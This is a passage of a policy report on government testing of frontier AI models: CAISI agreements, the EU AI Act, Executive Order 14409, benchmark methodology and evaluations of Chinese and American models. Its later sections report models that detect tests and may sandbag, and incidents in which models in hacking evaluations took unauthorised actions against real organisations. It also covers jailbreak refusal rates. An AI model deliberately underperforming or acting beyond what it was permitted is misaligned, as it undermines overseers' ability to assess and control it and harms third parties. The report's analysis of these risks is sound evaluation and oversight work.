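A company that signs an agreement gets free testing by people with knowledge it cannot easily buy. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the model could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company that signs can also tell customers that the government has examined its model,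 and it gains a regular contact in Washington, which is useful when officials are considering stricter rules.

A company can legally refuse to give the government access to a new model under Executive Order 14409. Reuters describes the framework as voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access. Herald Corp stated that the order obliges companies to provide this access, but this appears to be a mistake.

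A large AI company has reasons to be careful about refusing to let the government test its models. The government is a major customer, and MeriTalk noted recent Pentagon deals with big technology firms when it reported the May agreements. The government also has powers unrelated to testing. Reuters reported that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had been working with the government on tests since 2024, and there is no sign that the order was a punishment for withholding models from testers. But it shows that a testing agreement does not protect a company from other government action. Meta's lawyers could see the order as a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, or as a reason not to hand over information that officials might use against the company.

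Trade secrets are a more ordinary concern. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. CAISI works with five direct competitors, and its staff may later take jobs with any of them.

Well-established methods can limit these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, log everything the testers do, give them accounts that expire and show each tester only the information that person needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for studying sensitive material, and "clean teams", people who see confidential information but have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose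 a company's confidential information without authorisation, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information from the public. These protections probably make leaks by CAISI staff unlikely, but they are less effective at preventing people from using what they remember after changing jobs.

Protecting the developer also takes work by the developer's own staff, who have to prepare the special versions, supervise the connection and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce this burden. A company that already has such a system for CAISI could reuse much of it for other evaluators.

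### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies whether or not a company agrees. It sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that the leading American models exceed. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

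The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can first demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

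A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU officials who handle the material must protect trade secrets.

Under the Act, a developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it, whereas a medicine needs approval before it can be sold. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power is therefore strongest after release, while CAISI's agreements aim for access before it. The Commission's right to examine a model is still firmer than CAISI's.

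A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most serious risks, the time must be at least 20 business days. The code does not define appropriate access precisely. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring, at a minimum, access to the model's reasoning text and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, though they acknowledge that others could read it differently. These provisions cover evaluators who work with the company and are separate from the Commission's own right to investigate.

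Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act still applies to any model it offers in the EU. In the United States, a company that does not sign an agreement with CAISI has no equivalent legal obligation.

### Bills in Congress

Some proposals in Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, and others would make testing compulsory. A bill that did only the first would protect the centre from abolition by a future commerce secretary, but companies could still refuse testing, as they can now.

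Two bills of the first kind made progress in 2024: the House committee's AI Advancement and Reliability Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the second, which would have authorised the AI Safety Institute. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representative Obernolte's proposal for a permanent CAISI would revive the idea.

The main proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The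 bill would not require a model to achieve a particular test result before release.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It had not become law by 30 September 2026, when Duball reported that the United States would stick with self-regulation for major AI developers. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| | CAISI agreements | EU AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
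|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk in the EU | Yes, above the computing threshold |
| What access? | Terms unpublished; often includes reduced safeguards | Developer's interface or other technical means, including source code | Code, training data and weights on request |
| When? | Before and after release | Mainly after release | Before release |
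| Penalty for refusal | None known | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | At least $1 million a day |
| Status | Five companies have signed | Enforceable since August 2026 | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that good testing depends on help that a law cannot easily compel. A developer's engineers know which settings bring out a model's best performance, and under compulsion they might provide only what the statute lists. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers filter scores and lists of known weaknesses without any law requiring it. Methods also change quickly. A developer may find a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power than the thresholds in the EU law and the Senate bill, and legislators would then have to revise those thresholds.

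The argument for a legal duty is that a voluntary system lets developers refuse access, including those with the most reason to avoid scrutiny, and a developer that cooperates may lose time to a rival that does not. A statute would also bind the government. It could set out which models officials may examine, how long they may keep them and how a company can appeal. Some companies might prefer a duty with clear limits to the current mix of unpublished agreements and sudden national security orders.

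Five of the main developers signed agreements, but Meta went months without one, which is good evidence that voluntary access leaves gaps. A narrow law could close that gap by requiring developers to notify CAISI of their most capable models and provide access, while leaving the decision on release to the company. OpenAI has asked Congress for something close to this. But the access would be of limited use without more staff. If every major developer had to submit its models, CAISI on its present budget would have to either delay releases or test each model less thoroughly.

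## How the tests are run and what they can show

Once CAISI has a model, its testers have to design scored tasks that address a general worry, such as whether the model could help criminals break into companies. They make many choices in doing so, and some can shift the score by tens of percentage points.

### From a risk to a score

Testers begin by stating the risk precisely. They might ask whether a model can take over a small company's network without human help, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. In a post on measurement science, NIST complained that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid.

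The testers then choose tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Many hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. CAISI built one of these benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult puzzles on a platform developed by Arizona State University. Puzzles are easy to run and score, but a real attack takes many steps, so testers also build cyber ranges.

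Secret tasks are better than published ones because a model may have been trained on the published answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme from July 2026 that scores models on unseen test data. The scheme starts with models that handle both images and text.

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a program, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out its commands on a computer and returns the results. CAISI often uses a simple harness from Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Testers can work on elicitation by improving the prompts, adding tools, or allowing more tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

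Testers run each task several times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. A computer can usually do the scoring, but people should also read the records of the runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 6,390 records and found refusals and faulty tools that a pass rate alone would have hidden. A pass on a hacking test also shows little about a model's ability to hack if the model cheated, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

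Readers also need a baseline to judge a score. The British institute compared Claude Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones, its 32-step network, with the next best model's result and the time a person would need. Human baselines are expensive because testers have to pay experts. Comparing with older models is cheaper, but it is fair only if every model gets the same tools and budget.

Finally, the testers report how uncertain the result is, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model attempts each of a benchmark's 50 tasks ten times, and always solves 30 of them and never solves the other 20. Its success rate is 60%. If the testers treat all 500 results as independent, they will calculate a standard error of about 2 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500)). But the repeated attempts gave no extra information about how the model would do on new tasks, so the standard error should be calculated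 from the 50 tasks, which makes it about 7 points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50)). In its report AI 800-3, NIST argues for using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts. NIST tested the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

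### Why a low score may reflect a weak test

A success proves that a model can do a task, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, a tool it lacked or more time.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, steps or dollars a model can use. Until recently this did little harm. According to the AI Security Institute, many older models soon stopped improving because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Newer models make better use of a larger budget. The institute's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, showed that a higher cap changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI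 agents* reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25% with more computing, and that the newest models gained most. A cap that was adequate for last year's models may therefore hide some of the improvement in this year's models.

The harness can matter even more. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the organisation running a benchmark of reasoning puzzles tested one OpenAI model on the same puzzles with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. The lower score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but the higher one is probably more relevant to judging danger, since a determined attacker would also look for the best setup. A specialised harness may do part of the task itself, so testers need to know what it contributes.

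CAISI faces this trade-off too. In the DeepSeek evaluation described below, it allowed each model one million tokens, by a weighted count, for a hacking puzzle. The British institute has allowed up to 100 million for one attempt at The Last Ones, though that task is much longer. CAISI gave every model the same budget and a comparable harness, which makes the ranking fairer but could understate what all of the models can do. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of repairing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and names prompts, harness and token budget as likely causes.

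Testers can make a negative result more convincing by increasing the budget until the score stops rising, or by having a second team try different methods, but both cost money. When a small government testing centre reports that it found no dangerous ability, that result depends more than its other findings on how much effort its staff were able to make.

### Why a benchmark score is not a measure of harm

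A high score does not establish how much damage a model will do. For a model to cause damage, someone has to want to do harm, get past the safeguards, use the model's help successfully, and find a target that cannot defend itself. When the British institute published its first report on trends in AI ability, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the findings came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk.

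The gap between test scores and real-world harm is especially wide in biology. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score is clear evidence of extensive scientific knowledge, but it does not show whether a novice with the model could grow a dangerous virus, which would also take equipment, materials and practical skill. A fairly weak model could still do harm by helping thousands of people write fraudulent messages, which takes little ability.

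Human uplift studies come closer to measuring harm. Researchers give some people access to a model, give a comparison group only ordinary resources, and measure how much better the first group does. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems of such trials and possible solutions. One obvious problem is that a laboratory trial can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Uplift trials are therefore hard to fit into a few weeks of early access, whereas a benchmark can take days.

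Officials can also observe models doing real work. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the government's cyber centre is trying frontier models in its own defences. Those trials will show more about how useful the models are in everyday work than about what an attacker could achieve with them.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has written guidance on much of this, but the main document, NIST AI 800-2, was still a draft in early December 2026. CAISI released the draft, which deals with automated benchmark evaluations of language models, on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that it covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and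 at outside evaluators.

CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. It recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short, as is largely true of CAISI itself. It based the practices in its draft partly on its work with leading American developers, so the draft is also indirect evidence of how CAISI tests their models.

One response, from researchers at Princeton University, drew on their work on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an average score can hide differences in how agents fail. Two agents might both succeed 80% of the time, with one always solving the same four-fifths of the tasks and the other failing at random. A company could plan around the first agent's weaknesses, but the second may be more useful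 to an attacker who can simply try again.

NIST had not posted a final version of AI 800-2 by early December, eight months after comments closed. It had moved on to related subjects, including how to evaluate uplift. Its draft on that subject, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also published AI 800-4, on monitoring models after release.

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union are working on the same problems through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI founded in November 2024. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the practices that members agree on and the questions they have not settled. Common methods would let one government reuse another's results, which matters most to governments with small testing teams.

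### CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations. The ones on NIST's list of updates since June 2025 all assess Chinese models, with American models for comparison. This partly reflects CAISI's mission to compare American systems with those of adversaries. Results on models with public weights are also easier to publish, because CAISI owes their developers no confidentiality.

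In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that the models' security weaknesses and censorship could pose risks to application developers, consumers and national security. It also noted that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. A later evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

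CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 and described its method in far more detail than in its public statements about American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the overall set in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. To check that it had configured the model properly, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores. The table shows some of the results.

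| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
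| Combined capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the combined score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scaled the results so that a lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

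CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Both estimates could be honest, because the gap depends heavily on which tasks are tested. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests but did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on the partly private ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to familiar tests, or the private tasks may need abilities the model lacks, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

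The hacking result for DeepSeek is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest. The British institute, which assessed only hacking, put DeepSeek V4 and another open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. "About eight months" reasonably summarizes CAISI's tests, but a smaller gap is probably a better assumption for policy on hacking.

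DeepSeek V4 did better on cost. CAISI found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more. The rest of the report is more credible because CAISI published a finding favourable to a Chinese company.

CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed the next big Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access to the network. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it showed that a model anyone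 could soon download was capable of the attack.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, on a different set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 achieved no complete exploits, while the leading American models achieved 20. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August.

### What the public can learn about tests of American models

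The government once published much more about its tests of American models. In December 2024 the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart released a joint report on OpenAI's o1. US AISI (2024) explained how it built its test agents, how often it repeated tasks, how it calculated uncertainty and how staff reviewed the transcripts. This detail allowed outside specialists to criticise the method as well as read the scores.

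Outsiders rely mostly on developers' system cards for information about the American models of 2026, and developers choose what to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). In a separate document on the model's hacking ability, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are useful evidence, but OpenAI measured them on its own tests, and they cannot replace a CAISI report with CAISI's tasks, scores and margins of error.

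Evaluators outside the US government fill part of the gap. Irregular, a private security company that tests AI models, published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and the British institute still reports on American models in some detail.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The most informative recent example is from 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range to date. The earlier range, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route to success. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, because its builders wanted to learn whether a model could find a way in that nobody had prepared.

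Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. It also tested two earlier OpenAI models.

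| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), which is still enough to conclude that it usually succeeds under these conditions. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines favoured the fastest run, but the median is a better guide to a typical one.

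Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the institute said its results supported it.

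Three conditions of the test limit the conclusion. The most important is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. At the median pace, a real security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack and shut it down. There is some evidence that the model is weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved every challenge in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of those in evasion, almost the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol.

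The institute also switched off the safeguards against hacking. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but ordinary customers get the model with the safeguards on. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of the difference. If ten disguised requests each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI can restrict an account it considers risky. Someone who stole the model would not face these obstacles.

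The third limit arose because the testers misconfigured the range, so the models began with more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models can take over a network from inside, but provide less evidence about whether they could have broken in. The institute plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

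The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger one would take longer to explore but would probably offer more ways in, such as employees who can be tricked into giving away passwords. It is therefore hard to tell whether the small size helped or hindered the models. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a description of ability. But the results could overstate how often attacks on real companies would succeed, because nobody was defending the test network.

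Irregular was more cautious, concluding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected, or if the models in its tests started with less access or a smaller budget. "Hardened" has no standard definition, so a government that uses the term in a threshold has to say which defences it means.

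Both Astra models scored perfectly on Zero Energy the first time it was used, so the range can rank them only by time and cost, not by success rate. It had taken five months to build, and the institute had expected it to remain useful for much longer. Only seven months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the easier range.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models, such as Meta's Muse Spark, can detect that they are being tested, and the clues are hard to remove. In April 2026 the British institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A frontier model could probably pick up similar clues from file names, network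 addresses or the unusual tidiness of a simulated company.

A model that knows it is being tested can make itself look less able than it is, but not more able. It cannot pretend to take over a network if the testers check the result, so the Zero Energy successes are valid even if the models knew the company was invented. But it could fail deliberately, which is called sandbagging. The institute has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team hid it and another looked for it. Testers can also compare a model's written reasoning on tasks it passed and tasks it failed. If the developer allows it, they can train the model further on the task and see whether its score rises implausibly fast.

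Monitoring a model in real use can catch problems that a staged test misses, though only after the model has started work. OpenAI says it monitors everything its models do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and requires a model to pass a test of its behaviour before staff can use it.

### Tests that reach real systems

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

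The British institute had a similar problem in late July. Models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute was not aware of any real-world harm. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their misuse filters.

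These incidents show that a government testing centre can be a source of risk. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability and instruct it to attack, so the test environment has to prevent the harm that the safeguards normally would. The British institute took the obvious precaution of cutting the internet connection for Zero Energy, but that test also had a configuration error, even though experts had reviewed the range. A safe facility therefore needs several independent barriers, so that a model cannot escape because of one wrong setting, and staff who watch the runs live and can stop them.

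A model tested without internet access cannot look up documentation or download tools, so its score may be too low, and the missing connection is one more clue that it is in a test. Testers can build imitation websites and software libraries inside the sandbox, but someone has to write and maintain them. Complete isolation is also impossible while a model runs on its developer's servers, because the test computers have to exchange messages with it. To isolate the test completely, the developer would have to install a copy of the model inside the government's network, and that copy would need protection from theft.

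The British institute reported on 1 October that it had strengthened the security of its test environment but still had work to do. NIST published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. CAISI will need security engineers to apply such practices, and NIST's 2027 budget request includes few posts for them.

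## Executive Order 14409: the secret threshold and the 30-day early access

Executive Order 14409 created a second route for government testing, separate from CAISI's agreements. It directed the security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models before other outsiders. The White House finished the voluntary early-access part in August 2026 but did not publish it, so most public knowledge comes from the order's text and from unnamed people who attended briefings.

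### Who does what under section 3

Section 3 of the order, which is under 400 words long, gives three cabinet secretaries 60 days to build the benchmark and design the voluntary framework. They are the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director. The secretaries must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, though NIST could involve it.

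The secretaries must also set a threshold for hacking ability, and a model that passes it becomes a covered frontier model. The order states that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on this second list, so the government's measurement specialists have a say in how the test works but are not guaranteed one in how the NSA applies it.

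The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director determines. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so read literally, the director sets the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy institute, takes it to mean that the director decides which models have reached the threshold, which is also the interpretation in most press accounts. In practice the director probably has a large part in both decisions, because the NSA is one of the agencies that build the test.

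The order lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase that suggests the government is itself a trusted partner. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for partners. Small organisations could be candidates, because the order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

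The last clause of section 3 states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit requirement for new models. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that the clause does not address export controls and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers for the hacking test could therefore help produce the evidence for a compulsory restriction. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer that disputes a designation has little legal recourse under the order.

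### One imaginary model's path through the process

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in early January 2027. It plans to give Heron to 20 banks and security companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May.

| Date | Step | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | The developer asks whether Heron qualifies | The threshold, and whether officials tell developers what it is |
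| Mid-January | The government tests Heron's hacking ability | Who runs the test, the tasks, the computing budget, and whether the safeguards are off |
| Late January | The NSA director decides that Heron is a covered frontier model | Any deadline for the decision, any duty to give reasons, any appeal |
| 30 January | The 30 days of government access begin | What officials may do with Heron besides test it |
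| February | The developer and officials choose the partners | The criteria, and who has the last word |
| 1 March | The partners receive Heron | What happens if officials object |
| 1 May | The public receives Heron | Whether the government will confirm that it tested the model |

The developer's first problem is that it has its own hacking results but may not know how they compare with the secret threshold. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a sensible official would probably give a serious participant some idea of where the threshold is.

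The second row affects the result most. Two agencies could test Heron on the same tasks and disagree about whether it passed if they used different harnesses or token budgets. A threshold therefore means little unless the testers also fix those conditions.

The timing of the test is also unclear. The order provides 30 days of access to covered frontier models, but Heron is not one until the NSA director designates it. The government therefore needs some access before the 30 days start, and the order does not specify how much. A slow decision could delay the launch or shorten the later review.

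### Limits of the hacking test and the 30-day window

The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or that ignored its operators' instructions, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but a worrying result would not trigger the order's 30 days of access.

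The August framework may be somewhat broader. People briefed on it told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. National security risks could include biological weapons, but Axios found no clear definition of the term. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests simply as cybersecurity assessments.

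The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, which may be long before public release. In Heron's case, the government gets the model 91 days before the public does. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so another developer could give its model to partners one day and to the public the next. The order also does not explain how to count the 30 days if a developer skips the partner stage. Press accounts of the August framework refer to a 30-day review before release, which may reflect a change in the rule or may just be shorthand.

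Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days of access would comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in coverage: the review may be too short to find the risks, the criteria may be too narrow, and major developers may decline to take part. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources will be available for technical work such as the benchmark.

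### The postponed May draft

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of early access. The National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned order on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), and the president was expected to sign as soon as 21 May. Trump postponed the signing, and the version that followed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

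The cut matters less for hacking than for other risks. A team that already has a good cyber range can get useful results well within 30 days, as the British institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. But that range had taken five months to build, longer than either version of the order would have given testers after a model arrived. The longer period would have been more useful for biology, where testers may need to run trials with people.

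Ninety days would also have been a long wait for developers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. In a voluntary system, a review longer than that gap would have given companies a strong reason to refuse it.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had met the order's 60-day deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

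It is unclear what those companies promised. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that they agreed to the proposed arrangement. Six days later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described one. The two accounts could both be right if the companies accepted the rules in general without committing to submit any particular model.

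The reported definition covers only "state-of-the-art" models, and that status is relative while the hacking threshold is fixed. A model could therefore meet the classified threshold but fall outside the framework once better models appeared, even though it could be just as useful to an attacker.

The framework also excludes open-weight models, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exclusion is practical for Chinese models, since Washington could hardly expect their developers to hand them over before release, and CAISI can test the weights after publication. It is harder to defend for American developers. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than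 for closed ones.

Officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. This lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix what they find. The request is also in some tension with the order, which lets developers ask about models still under development.

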